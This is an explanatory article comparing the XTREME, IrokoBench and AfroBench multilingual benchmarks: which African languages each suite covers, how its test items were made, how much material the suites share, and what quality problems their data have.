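# Multilingual benchmarks for language models: XTREME, IrokoBench and AfroBench compared

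## What multilingual benchmarks are and how the three suites came about

A multilingual benchmark tests how well a language model works in more than one language, using questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the model's responses. A benchmark suite is a group of these tests that researchers run under fixed rules and report together. XTREME (2020) covers 40 languages from around the world. IrokoBench (2024) and AfroBench (first preprint 2023, current form 2025) focus on African languages. Earlier large evaluations had usually included only a handful of these languages.

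Researchers need multilingual benchmarks because a model's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tested two models released that year, Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B and OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o, on the same 250 school maths problems in English and a range of African languages. The models scored about the same in English, where Gemma got 86% right and GPT-4o 84%. In Yoruba, which about 46 million people speak, Gemma got 22% and GPT-4o 62%, and in Amharic they got 34% and 58%.

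Solving a maths problem in Yoruba requires both reading Yoruba and doing arithmetic, while the English version tests only the arithmetic. Models learn to read a language from text, and most languages have little of it. MADLAD, a cleaned collection of web text, contains about 9 million megabytes of English, 509 megabytes of Amharic and 239 megabytes of Yoruba. English is a high-resource language, with plenty of digital text and labelled data for training and testing models. Yoruba and Amharic are low-resource languages, as are most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

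The three suites also span a change in how people build language models. XTREME tests multilingual encoders, which turn a piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An encoder learns to do this by filling in words that have been hidden in ordinary sentences. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, trained this way on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, and XLM-R on more than ten times as much text from the web, in 100 languages. Before an encoder can do a particular task, someone has to fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of that task, such as pairs of sentences marked as having the same meaning or not.

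IrokoBench and AfroBench test large language models (LLMs), which generate text and need no further training for a new task. The tester writes a prompt containing an instruction and a question, and the model writes an answer.

### The two meanings of "zero-shot"

All three suites report "zero-shot" results, and the word does not mean the same thing in XTREME as in the other two.

In XTREME, "zero-shot" is short for zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, where "zero" is the number of labelled examples used to train the model in the target language. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) includes a test of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The tester fine-tunes an encoder on 392,702 labelled pairs of English sentences, then tests it on 5,010 pairs in each of the other languages, including Swahili. The score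 measures how well the English training carries over to each language.

Hu and colleagues chose English as the training language for practical reasons. Many of the tasks have training data only in English, and using one source language means a model can be trained once per task and then tested in every language. They concede that English is not the best source for every target language.

In IrokoBench and AfroBench, zero-shot means that the prompt contains no worked examples and the tester does no training. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question, usually five, or eight for maths. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a Yoruba question. Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five of them fail to grow; how many does he have? Without examples, GPT-4o answered only, in Yoruba, that Ryan has 30 flowers. With eight solved problems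 in the prompt, it worked through 2 × 15 = 30 and 30 − 5 = 25, the correct answer. Ojo and colleagues picked this single question from a task where examples helped a good deal, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence about GPT-4o's Yoruba.

The "zero" in this second sense describes only the prompt. An LLM may have been trained on thousands of similar tasks, in English or in other languages, and developers of commercial models seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

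Adelani and colleagues use "zero-shot" in both senses for the same test. They fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder trained on text in 76 mostly African languages, on 400,000 English NLI pairs and tested it on pairs in African languages. They also gave the African pairs to LLMs in prompts without examples. The encoder's results measure transfer from English after heavy training on the task, while the LLMs' results measure how well general-purpose models do from a prompt alone. A table that mixed the two without a note would mislead readers.

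### XTREME and its successors

Junjie Hu and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University built XTREME with Sebastian Ruder of DeepMind and three colleagues at Google Research. The name loosely stands for Cross-lingual Transfer Evaluation of Multilingual Encoders. English already had GLUE and SuperGLUE, suites that score one model on many tasks. Multilingual encoders had no equivalent. Each research group tested on its own small selection of tasks, often translation or text classification, and often in closely related languages.

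Another reason Hu and colleagues wanted many tasks was that a model can pass a single test for the wrong reasons. Earlier work had found that keyword matching was enough to solve one popular multilingual classification dataset, and that the English data behind the NLI test contains superficial cues to the right answer.

XTREME's nine tasks fall into four groups. Two tasks involve classifying sentence pairs (NLI and paraphrase detection), and two involve tagging words, one by part of speech and the other by type of named entity. In three question-answering tasks, the model marks the span of a passage that answers a question. In two retrieval tasks, it finds the sentence in another language that matches a given one. Unlike the other tasks, retrieval involves no fine-tuning; the tester compares the encoder's vectors for each sentence. Every task had to be trainable in under a day on a single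 GPU so that groups with small budgets could take part.

Encoders improved quickly but unevenly on XTREME. *XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average score on the public leaderboard had risen from 55.8 to 81.4 by April 2021. Much of the gain came from retrieval, where the score rose from 47.7 to 92.7, while question answering and word tagging improved only slightly.

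Their revised suite, XTREME-R, therefore dropped two tasks that had little room left and covered few languages: PAWS-X, the paraphrase test, and BUCC, which asks for matching sentences in English and four other languages. It added three harder ones, which brought the total to ten:

- XCOPA gives a premise and asks which of two sentences follows from it causally. The best models scored about 70% on it, against almost 95% on the English original.
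- LAReQA asks a question that has eleven correct answers, each in a different language. The model must rank all eleven above every wrong answer in a pool of some 13,000 sentences.
- Mewsli-X takes a name from a news text and asks for the matching description out of a million candidates in 50 languages.

XTREME-R also increased the number of languages from 40 to 50, adding Wolof, Haitian Creole and Cusco Quechua, among others. Translators used templates to write its diagnostic questions in all 50 languages, so that researchers could see which specific skills a model lacked.

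Models were still fine-tuned in English, and Ruder and colleagues thought this caused some of the remaining gap between English and other languages, because fine-tuning on English favours English. Models trained on data in each language performed more evenly across languages.

Ruder, Clark and colleagues (2023) argued in *XTREME-UP* that zero-shot transfer is scientifically interesting but doesn't reflect how anyone would build a tool for a small language. Someone who wants a Zulu voice assistant can usually pay a few people to label some Zulu data. The suite therefore allows unlimited training data in high-resource languages but, for each of its 88 under-represented languages, only as many examples per task as a trained annotator could produce in eight hours. For translation, at about four minutes a sentence, that is 120 sentences.

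XTREME-UP also criticised earlier suites for favouring tasks that already had data, whether or not they were useful to speakers. Its nine tasks are things people do with a phone or computer: speech recognition, reading text from scanned pages, autocomplete, conversion between scripts, translation, question answering, finding passages that answer a question, finding names in text, and turning a spoken-style request into a command.

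XTREME-UP also has a prompting track, with an English instruction and five examples in the target language. In the first results, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM mostly scored lower than fine-tuned models about a hundredth of its size. About 78% of Flan-PaLM's training text was English, and the model is now several generations old, so the result is better evidence about models from 2023 than about prompting in general.

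### IrokoBench

By 2024 attention had moved to LLMs, and African languages lacked hard questions to test them with. Datasets existed for sorting news by topic, finding names and translating sentences, but for reasoning there was little beyond Swahili, which XNLI (the NLI set in XTREME) and XCOPA both include. Some researchers had filled such gaps elsewhere by machine-translating English benchmarks. Adelani and colleagues decided against this because translation errors end up in the test and because machine translation is weakest for African languages.

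They paid professional translators instead. IrokoBench, named after the *ìrókò*, a durable West African hardwood, came out as a preprint in June 2024. Its 27 authors include many members of Masakhane, a research community that works on language technology for African languages. Adelani and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper Award for it at NAACL 2025, the conference of the Nations of the Americas Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The suite covers 17 African languages, though Vai appears only in the maths task.

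IrokoBench has three tasks. One of them, AfriXNLI, extends XNLI to more African languages, with 600 pairs of test sentences in each. In one pair, the first sentence is "so I'm not really sure why" and the second is "I am certain as to the reason why", so the right answer is contradiction. If the second sentence is instead "I don't know why he transferred schools", the answer is neutral, because the speaker may be unsure about something else.

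AfriMMLU tests knowledge with 500 multiple-choice questions from five subjects: elementary mathematics, high-school geography, high-school microeconomics, international law and global facts. The questions come from MMLU, a large English exam for language models. An invented example is "Which of these countries has no coastline?", with the options (A) Ghana, (B) Kenya, (C) Uganda and (D) Senegal. The model has to pick C.

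AfriMGSM is the maths task, with 250 grade-school word problems, including the one about Ryan's flowers. It has no answer options, so a lucky guess is far less likely than in AfriMMLU, and the final number must match the correct answer exactly.

### AfroBench

AfroBench began before IrokoBench, as a November 2023 preprint, *How good are large language models on African languages?*, by Jessica Ojo, Kelechi Ogueji, Pontus Stenetorp and David Adelani. It used conventional tasks such as classification and question answering. Ojo, Stenetorp and Adelani then worked on IrokoBench. An enlarged version of the 2023 study, *AfroBench*, appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

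Test sets for African languages existed before AfroBench, but they were scattered and hard to find. Megaverse, a large multilingual evaluation of LLMs, had tested African languages only on part-of-speech tagging, name recognition and one kind of question answering. It left out the African part of Belebele, a reading-comprehension set with almost thirty African languages. To address this, Ojo and colleagues gathered 22 datasets for 15 tasks in 64 African languages (a table in the same paper gives the number as 60) and set up a public leaderboard, to which they intend to add new models as they come out.

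Nine of the datasets test language understanding, six test question answering and knowledge, one tests maths, and six require longer text such as translations and summaries. They include all three IrokoBench datasets and MasakhaNER-X, the name-finding set from XTREME-UP, on which Adelani was also an author. Only AfriADR is new. It contains sentences in five languages with the accents and tone marks removed, which the model must restore. This matters in a language like Yoruba, where the marks tell words apart.

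Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 per model to run all of AfroBench on GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they also defined AfroBench-Lite, which has seven tasks in 14 African languages and English.

| | XTREME | IrokoBench | AfroBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how well encoders carry a task over from English to other languages | Test LLMs on reasoning and knowledge in African languages | Bring existing African-language tests together and keep scoring new LLMs on them |
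| Tasks | 9 | 3 | 15, with 22 datasets |
| Languages | 40, worldwide | 17 African, plus English and French | 64 African, plus English, French, Portuguese and Arabic |
| Model type | Multilingual encoders | LLMs, with fine-tuned encoders for comparison on NLI | LLMs, with fine-tuned models for comparison where training data exist |
| Meaning of "zero-shot" | No labelled examples in the target language | No worked examples in the prompt | No worked examples in the prompt |
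| Form of answer | A label, a tag on each word, a stretch of a given passage, or a matching sentence | One of three labels, one of four letters, or a number | Generated text: a label, letter, number, tagged sentence, translation or summary |

Researchers were still using the African suites in 2026. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that further trains open models on African-language text, used AfroBench as its main benchmark. It ran the AfroBench-Lite tasks in every African language their datasets contain, many more than the official 14. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) ran AfroBench-Lite on several LLMs, including Gemini 2.0, by then an old model.

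## Which languages each suite covers

XTREME covers 40 languages, IrokoBench 17 and AfroBench 64, but these counts are hard to compare. A suite can count a language that appears in only one small test, and each suite chose its languages by a different method. XTREME considered how much text a language has online, IrokoBench needed professional translators for every language, and AfroBench took its languages from existing datasets.

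### XTREME's selection rule

Hu and colleagues wanted languages with enough text for an encoder to learn from. They estimated the amount from the number of articles in each language's Wikipedia, then chose in three steps:

1. They took the 100 Wikipedias with the most articles in December 2019.
2. From these they kept every language that appears in at least three of XTREME's nine datasets. This gave 19 languages, most of them Indo-European or major world languages.
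3. They added 21 languages that appear in at least one dataset and come from less represented families, aiming for two languages per family.

The resulting 40 languages include Basque and Korean, which have no known relatives, and the other 38 come from 12 families. The paper's table of languages doesn't quite fit the second step. It lists 31 languages with three or more datasets and exactly 19 with four or more, so the threshold may have been four. If so, according to the same table, no language native to sub-Saharan Africa was added at that step.

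The first step makes sense for a test of transfer from English. If the encoder was trained on almost no text in a language, a low score in that language is unsurprising and is weak evidence about transfer.

The size of a Wikipedia has little to do with how many people speak the language. Estonian, with about a million speakers, had some 200,000 articles, while Yoruba, with about 46 million, had 30,000, the fewest of any language in XTREME. Wikipedia depends on volunteers who have time and internet access and choose to write in that language. Adelani and colleagues point out that African countries teach many technical subjects only in English or French, and people who study a subject in English will probably write about it in English too. Other web text is also uneven. In MADLAD, Kinyarwanda has 749 megabytes for about 10 million speakers, while Hausa has 630 megabytes for 77 million.

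The other two steps narrow the field further. A language with a large enough Wikipedia also had to appear in one of nine existing datasets, and most African languages appeared in none. The family rule then treats very large and very small families alike. Indo-European has 16 places, while Niger-Congo, which contains most of the languages of sub-Saharan Africa, got two, for Swahili and Yoruba. Afro-Asiatic also got two, for Arabic and Hebrew, so Hausa, Amharic, Oromo and Somali are all missing.

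### African languages in XTREME and XTREME-R

In XTREME, "covering" a language means having proper test data for it in at least one task. Hu and colleagues say openly that this gives only a "glimpse" of how well a model generalises. Their per-language results show how much testing each African language gets:

- Swahili is in four tasks: NLI, one of the question-answering sets (TyDiQA), name-finding and sentence matching.
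- Afrikaans is in three: part-of-speech tagging, name-finding and sentence matching. It is a Germanic language close to Dutch, so an encoder gets help from its relatives.
- Yoruba is in two, part-of-speech tagging and name-finding.
- Arabic is in seven, though XTREME has a single entry for it and doesn't separate the varieties that people speak in North Africa.

The overview table in the same paper lists only three datasets for Swahili and one for Yoruba, and it gives Yoruba's script as Arabic, though Yoruba is normally written in Latin letters. The results are the better guide to coverage, because a language has a score only in tasks that tested it.

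A task can cover a language with little test data. The part-of-speech test sets range from 47 sentences in one language to more than 20,000 in another. For a broader comparison, Hu and colleagues machine-translated the English NLI test and one question-answering test into all the languages that lacked them, including Yoruba and Afrikaans. They used these versions only for analysis, so the counts above don't include them.

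Wolof was the only African language among the ten that XTREME-R added. Its Wikipedia had about 2,000 articles, a fifteenth as many as Yoruba's, so Ruder and colleagues had evidently relaxed the earlier requirement for text. Wolof is in one of the ten tasks. It also appears in Mewsli-X, where the correct description of a name is in Wolof for 37 of the 15,000 test items. The number of tasks that include Swahili rose to five, since XTREME-R kept the previous four and added XCOPA, although the suite's own table lists four. Yoruba remained in two tasks.

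### IrokoBench's languages

Adelani and colleagues set no minimum for online text. They wanted widely spoken languages from several parts of the continent, and ended up with these:

- West Africa: Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Twi, Vai, Wolof and Yoruba
- East Africa: Amharic, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Oromo and Swahili
- Southern Africa: Sesotho, Shona, Xhosa and Zulu
- Central Africa: Lingala

Thirteen of the 17 languages are Niger-Congo, and eight of those are Bantu languages, a branch spoken in central, eastern and southern Africa. Hausa, Amharic and Oromo are Afro-Asiatic. Vai, from Liberia and Sierra Leone, is a Mande language with about 140,000 speakers. A selection rule like XTREME's would have excluded most of the 17. The amount of text in MADLAD ranges from 2,400 megabytes for Swahili to 5 for Wolof, and there is no figure for Vai.

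IrokoBench does not cover Nilo-Saharan languages, such as Luo, Dinka and Kanuri, or Austronesian languages, whose main African member is Malagasy. It also leaves out Khoisan, the click languages of southern Africa. Adelani and colleagues say they either had no contact with professional translators or didn't have the budget, so the gaps are not evidence of how well models handle these languages.

The IrokoBench paper gives the number of African languages sometimes as 17 and sometimes as 16. The difference is Vai, which appears only in the maths task and which Adelani and colleagues leave out of their averages. A published IrokoBench average for African languages therefore covers 16. The paper gives 15 for AfriXNLI because the original XNLI already included Swahili, so the team translated the test into only the other 15.

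### AfroBench's languages

AfroBench's list is much longer because Ojo and colleagues were collecting datasets, and each one brought its own languages with it. They divide the 64 like this:

| Family or group | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic-Congo (the main part of Niger-Congo) | 40 | Yoruba, Swahili, Wolof, Ghomálá' |
| Afro-Asiatic | 12 | Hausa, Amharic, Somali, Moroccan Arabic |
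| Nilotic | 7 | Luo, Dinka, Acholi |
| Indo-European | 2 | Afrikaans, Mozambican Portuguese |
| Creoles | 2 | Nigerian Pidgin, Kabuverdianu (Cape Verde) |
| Austronesian | 1 | Malagasy |

This fills two of IrokoBench's three gaps, but there is still no Khoisan language.

AfroBench's figure of 64 languages is somewhat generous, and a stricter count would be a little lower. It counts Kanuri twice, once in Latin script and once in Arabic script, and counts Algerian, Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic as four languages. Standard Arabic serves as a high-resource language for comparison. A second table, which shows the datasets for each language, has 65 rows. It gives Oromo two codes, includes Venda, which is missing from the main list, and omits N'Ko, which is on the main list.

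The datasets vary widely in how many African languages they cover. The translation set FLORES has 57, the topic classification set SIB-200 has 53, and Belebele has 29. AfriMGSM, the only maths test, has 17, and AfriMMLU and AfriXNLI have 16 each. Uhura, a set of science questions, has 6, and NaijaRC, a reading test for Nigerian languages, has 3. African languages are better represented in classification and text generation than in reasoning and question answering. A model's average for topic classification therefore covers about three times as many languages as its average for maths.

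The number of datasets per language in AfroBench is just as uneven. Ojo and colleagues report that 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five datasets, and they call conclusions about these languages tentative. Thirteen languages are in ten or more datasets, eight are in six to nine, and 44 are in five or fewer. Umbundu, with about 7 million speakers in southern Africa, has two datasets, FLORES and SIB-200. Ateso has only SALT, a Ugandan translation set, so AfroBench tests models in Ateso only on translation.

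The tests also differ in size. Most languages in MasakhaNER-X, the named entity recognition dataset, have 900 to 1,000 test sentences, but Luo has 185. NaijaRC has between 80 and 190 questions per language.

Other evaluations of African languages make a similar trade between the number of languages and the number of tasks. *ChatGPT-MT*, a 2023 study, covered 57 African languages but only one task, translation. Megaverse included 16 African languages but tested them on only a few of its 16 tasks. AfroBench has many tasks and many languages, but relatively few of the languages appear in most of the tasks.

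### AfroBench-Lite

AfroBench-Lite, the cheaper version, avoids much of this unevenness by using fewer languages. Its seven datasets are SIB-200 for topics, Injongo-Intent for identifying what a user wants (such as freezing a bank account), AfriXNLI, Belebele, AfriMMLU, AfriMGSM and FLORES. Its 14 African languages are Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Sesotho, Shona, Swahili, Wolof, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

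AfroBench-Lite's 14 languages are IrokoBench's 17 without Ewe, Twi and Vai. Three of its seven datasets come from IrokoBench, so any language from outside IrokoBench would have been missing from those three tasks. Eleven of the 14 are Niger-Congo languages, eight of them Bantu, and the other three are Afro-Asiatic. Like IrokoBench, AfroBench-Lite has no Nilo-Saharan language, no Malagasy and no creole. The missing creoles include Nigerian Pidgin, which has about 121 million speakers, more than any other language on AfroBench's list.

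The subset's languages range widely in how much text they have, from Swahili to Wolof, and models' scores roughly follow those amounts. However, AfroBench's table of datasets has no tick for Sesotho under SIB-200 or Belebele, so either the table is missing ticks or Sesotho's average in the subset comes from five tasks while other languages have seven.

### Four languages across the suites

Coverage of Swahili, Yoruba, Wolof and Ghomálá' differs widely between the suites, though each language appears in at least one. The table lists these four and a few others, with the number of XTREME and IrokoBench tasks and AfroBench datasets that test each language. It also gives AfroBench's and IrokoBench's estimates of speaker numbers, which include second-language speakers.

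| Language | Speakers | XTREME (of 9) | XTREME-R (of 10) | IrokoBench (of 3) | AfroBench (of 22) | In AfroBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 46 million | 2 | 2 | 3 | 21 | Yes |
| Hausa | 77 million | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 | Yes |
| Swahili | 71–106 million | 4 | 5 | 3 | 18 | Yes |
| Wolof | 5 million | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | Yes |
| Luo | 4 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Ghomálá' | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |
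| Afrikaans | 7 million | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Umbundu | 7 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Vai | 140,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not listed | No |

**Swahili** is the only one of the four with a fairly broad set of tests in every suite. Even XTREME tests whether a model can answer questions about a Swahili passage and judge whether one Swahili sentence follows from another. Only four AfroBench datasets lack Swahili, and two of those are for Nigerian languages.

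**Yoruba** appears in more AfroBench datasets than any other language and is missing only from SALT. XTREME includes it only in the two word-tagging tasks, which test whether an encoder can label nouns and verbs and spot the names of people and places. A good Yoruba result in XTREME doesn't show that the encoder can tell what a Yoruba sentence means.

**Wolof** is absent from XTREME, but XTREME-R covers it in one task and IrokoBench in all three. AfroBench's table marks 12 datasets as including Wolof. AfriMGSM is not marked, but IrokoBench reports Wolof scores on that test, so 13 is the better count.

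**Ghomálá'** is a language of Cameroon, and AfroBench is the only suite here that includes it. AfroBench's four Ghomálá' datasets cover part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition, translation (MAFAND) and accent restoration (AfriADR). AfriADR and MAFAND aren't independent, because Ojo and colleagues built AfriADR from MAFAND's sentences. None of the four datasets tests question answering, reasoning or problem solving, so AfroBench's overall maths score doesn't measure how well a model does maths in Ghomálá'.

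### Compared with the number of languages in Africa

Linguists usually estimate that Africa has around 2,000 languages, though the count depends on where one draws the line between a language and a dialect. On that estimate, AfroBench's 64 are about 3% of the total and IrokoBench's 17 are less than 1%. XTREME has four at most, counting Arabic and Afrikaans. AfroBench has ten or more datasets, enough to test several abilities, for only 13 languages, which is also less than 1% of the total.

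The share of people covered is much larger, because the suites include most of the continent's biggest languages. An exact figure is hard to give because many Africans speak several languages, so adding up speaker counts that include second-language speakers would count the same people more than once. Some large languages, such as Sukuma in Tanzania and Makhuwa in Mozambique, are in none of the suites. These two each have several million speakers, many more than Vai or Ghomálá'.

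## Where the test questions come from

Every test item needs some text in the target language and a correct answer. The text may come from people who wrote it in that language or from a translation. The correct answer may come from an annotator, from the original item or from a computer program. XTREME, IrokoBench and AfroBench use four combinations:

| Method | Source of the text | Source of the correct answer | Examples |
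|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Translators working from English or French | The original item | XNLI, AfriMMLU |
| Native annotation | Speakers of the language | Annotators who know the language | TyDi QA, AfriSenti, MasakhaNER |
| Automatic labelling | Speakers of the language | A program | WikiANN |
| Machine translation | A translation system | The original item | XTREME's extra test sets |

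### Four ways to make a test item

Crowd workers created XNLI's sentence pairs in English and labeled them, and professional translators put the pairs into the other languages. The advantage is that every language gets the same questions, so a model's Swahili and English scores measure the same reasoning.

Translating a test question can make its label wrong. In an invented example, "she paid the driver" and "he paid the driver" contradict each other in English if they describe the same event. Yoruba uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the two sentences can have the same translation, and the correct label becomes entailment. If nobody relabels the pair, a model that reads the Yoruba correctly is marked wrong.

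Translated text also tends to have unnatural wording, which researchers call translationese. Hu and colleagues note that translations use a narrower range of words than original text, and that even a human-translated test may therefore understate how well a model generalises. A translated test could also overstate it, since a translation that follows English word order closely may be easier for a model that learned mostly from English.

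TyDi QA, one of XTREME's three question-answering sets, has natively annotated questions, which people wrote without seeing the answer. In the other two sets, XQuAD and MLQA, the question writers had the passage in front of them and reused its words, so a model can sometimes find the answer by matching words. TyDi QA's questions share about a third as many words with their passages as XQuAD's do, and half as many as MLQA's.

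AfriSenti uses tweets in African languages, which native speakers labelled as positive, negative or neutral. MasakhaNER uses African-language news, in which speakers marked the names of people, places and organisations. Datasets like these test the language as people use it, but the texts differ from language to language. If a model scores 70 on Hausa tweets and 60 on Yoruba tweets, the Yoruba tweets may be harder.

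WikiANN, XTREME's name-finding test, also uses text written by speakers, in this case from Wikipedia, but a program labeled the names. If a Yoruba article links to the page on Lagos, the program looks up Lagos in a database or follows the link to the English version of the page, identifies Lagos as a place, and labels the linked words as a location. It then trains a tagger on these labels to find names that have no link, and keeps the sentences that look most reliable. This method lets WikiANN cover 176 languages with little manual work.

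Some of the automatic labels in WikiANN, XTREME's name-finding dataset, will be wrong, so a model can lose points for correct answers. XTREME's table of datasets describes WikiANN as "independently annotated", the same description it gives TyDi QA, so a reader could wrongly think that people labelled it. Name-finding is one of only two XTREME tasks that include Yoruba, so half of the suite's Yoruba evidence depends on automatic labels.

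Machine translation is the cheapest method. Hu and colleagues used it for their extra NLI and question-answering test sets. To see whether the results were trustworthy, they ran mBERT on human and machine translations of the same items:

- On XNLI, the machine-translated version overstated mBERT's accuracy by 2.4 points.
- On XQuAD, it understated mBERT's F1 by 3.0 points. F1 measures how far the words the model marked overlap with the correct answer. The share of answers that matched exactly was only 0.2 points lower.

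Hu and colleagues considered this close enough for analysis. But the two errors go in opposite directions, so no single correction works for machine-translated tests. A plausible explanation is that machine translations are more literal and so easier for a model fine-tuned in English, while question answering is harder because the answer has to match an exact stretch of the translated passage.

The check also covered few of the languages where machine translation is weakest. Swahili is the only language native to sub-Saharan Africa with a human-translated XNLI set in XTREME, and XQuAD includes no language native to the region. Across the 14 XNLI languages, mBERT tended to do better where the machine translation was closer to the human one (a correlation of 0.57 with BLEU, which measures shared word sequences). A low score on machine-translated Yoruba could therefore come from a weak encoder,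 a bad translation or both.

### How IrokoBench's translators worked

Adelani and colleagues began with three English datasets and took a sample that they could afford to translate.

AfriXNLI contains 450 of the roughly 2,500 development pairs in XNLI and 600 of the roughly 5,000 test pairs. The pairs come in equal numbers from ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, fiction, travel writing, government documents and letters, so there are 60 test pairs of each kind. AfriMGSM uses all 250 problems from MGSM, an existing multilingual maths set.

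AfriMMLU required more selection. MMLU has 57 subjects, including specialised ones such as professional law and professional medicine. Adelani and colleagues looked for subjects that were not tied to one culture and were simple to translate. Because African schools often teach technical subjects in English or French, a translator may have no established Luganda or Shona term to use. They chose five subjects, which gave 608 questions, 500 of them for testing (100 per subject). The test therefore gives little evidence of whether a model can discuss medicine in Igbo.

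A coordinator for each of the 16 languages recruited professional translators. The work took about two months, starting with the NLI pairs and ending with AfriMMLU. Pay differed by country. Translating 1,020 NLI pairs cost $549.78 in South Africa and $355.86 in Nigeria, or about 54 and 35 cents a pair.

Most translators worked from English. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators came from French-speaking areas and worked from French, so Adelani and colleagues first had AfriMMLU professionally translated into French. XNLI already included a French translation of the English NLI questions. Text in these three languages was therefore translated twice, which gave the meaning more chances to shift, though the translators also knew English and could check the original when the French was unclear.

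The coordinators then reviewed the translations and corrected poor ones, and the translators got paid only after that. Adelani and colleagues don't report how many sentences the coordinators changed, and they didn't have a second person rate the final text.

Adelani and colleagues checked the NLI translations automatically with AfriCOMET, a model that compares a translation with its source and rates its quality, usually from 0 to 1. Most sentences scored between 0.7 and 1.0 in about 13 languages, but the average was only around 0.5 for Lingala, Twi and Wolof. They concluded that the scores for these three were unreliable, because AfriCOMET is built on AfroXLMR, an encoder that had not been trained on them. Earlier work supports this conclusion for Twi, where AfriCOMET's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with human judgements.

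This explanation may be incomplete, because according to the same paper, AfroXLMR was not trained on Ewe or Luganda either, and those two languages don't stand out in the same way. In any case, Adelani and colleagues could not use the check to judge the quality of the Lingala, Twi and Wolof translations, two of which had been translated by way of French.

Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2025) used a stricter procedure in *Bridging the Gap* to translate Winogrande, a set of 3,674 questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, into eight African languages. One person translated each question, a second checked and corrected it, and two more rated the result as good, understandable or wrong. The first two could use machine translation as long as they checked its output by hand. Alhanai and colleagues published the first drafts and ratings with the final text, so anyone can see where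 the translators had trouble.

Even after this process, about 5% of the questions seem to be poorly translated. The raters judged another one in five to be decently translated but possibly strange to a native speaker because of their cultural content. IrokoBench has no comparable figures, so its share of bad questions is unknown.

Alhanai and colleagues also translated three medical sections of MMLU, the kind of subject IrokoBench avoided. They hired a professional firm whose translators had experience in the field. The firm charged $11,232 for 688 questions in eight languages, or about $2 per question per language.

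### Where AfroBench's datasets come from

AfroBench inherits whatever methods its datasets used. Sorted by origin, its 22 datasets look like this, with the number of test items per language in brackets:

| Origin | Datasets |
|---|---|
| People translated the text from English or French | FLORES (1,012), NTREX (2,000), MAFAND (1,000–2,000), SALT (500), SIB-200 (204), Belebele (900), AfriXNLI (600), AfriMMLU (500), OpenAI's MMLU translation (14,042), AfriMGSM (250), Uhura (300–500), NollySenti (500) |
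| People labelled African-language text or wrote questions in the language | MasakhaPOS (500–700), MasakhaNER-X (mostly 900–1,000), MasakhaNEWS (200–948), AfriSenti (mostly 950–4,500), AfriHate (323–1,600), Injongo-Intent (640), AfriQA (250–500), NaijaRC (80–190) |
| A program collected African-language articles with their published summaries | XL-Sum (mostly 500–1,300) |
| A program altered translated text | AfriADR (1,430–1,579) |

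Twelve of AfroBench's 22 datasets are translations. The native datasets mostly involve classifying or tagging text, while the tests of maths, inference and school knowledge are all translated. If a model does well on sentiment and badly on maths, the cause could be the task, the translated text or both, and AfroBench has no native maths test that would separate them.

AfroBench-Lite relies more on translation, with six of its seven datasets translated. The exception is Injongo-Intent. Native speakers of 16 African languages produced the requests in *INJONGO*, which cover banking, travel, home and dining, so the text didn't start as English.

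AfriADR, the accent-restoration test, needed no new annotation. Ojo and colleagues took sentences in Ghomálá', Fon, Igbo, Wolof and Yoruba from MAFAND, a news translation set, and used a program to strip out all the accents and other marks. The Yoruba word *ṣùgbọ́n* ("but"), for example, becomes *sugbon*. The stripped sentence is the question and the original is the answer. This produced 7,567 test items across the five languages.

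The answer key is only as accurate as the marks in the original text. If a MAFAND translator left out a tone mark, a model that correctly restores it loses points. Some sentences may also have more than one sensible reading once the marks are removed, but only the translator's version counts as correct.

### The same questions in several suites

XTREME, IrokoBench and AfroBench share so much material that when all three rate one model above another, their agreement doesn't count as three separate confirmations.

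XNLI is the clearest example of test questions shared between the benchmarks. XTREME uses it directly, IrokoBench translated part of it to make AfriXNLI, and AfroBench and AfroBench-Lite include AfriXNLI. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, compared the English part of AfriXNLI with XNLI and found that 1,047 of the 1,050 pairs were identical, character for character, so a model trained on XNLI's test data may have seen the answers. The Swahili pairs also come from XNLI. A Swahili NLI score in AfroBench therefore covers 600 of the 5,010 questions that XTREME uses.

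AfroBench contains all of IrokoBench, which supplies three of the 22 datasets in the full suite and three of the seven in AfroBench-Lite. When IrokoBench and AfroBench rank models similarly, part of the agreement comes from counting the same answers twice.

Some of AfroBench's tasks also overlap with each other. SIB-200 adds topic labels to sentences from FLORES, and Belebele adds questions to short FLORES passages. All three are in AfroBench-Lite, along with three tasks from IrokoBench, so six of its seven tasks come from two translation projects. AfriMMLU and OpenAI's MMLU translation also come from the same English exam, so a model tested in a language that both cover probably gets some questions twice, in different translations.

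Translating a FLORES sentence takes more than naming its topic, and a model can do well on one task and badly on the other. But a mistake in the shared text can affect several scores at once, and the suites can't be used to check each other's data.

### A probable fault in the Lingala data

IrokoBench's Lingala NLI scores look wrong. Every model in Adelani and colleagues' main NLI results scored between 31.5% and 33.5% in Lingala. Each question has three possible answers, and each answer is correct equally often, so guessing gets about 33% on average. On 600 such questions, random guessing would usually score between about 30% and 37%, so none of the models' scores can be distinguished from guessing.

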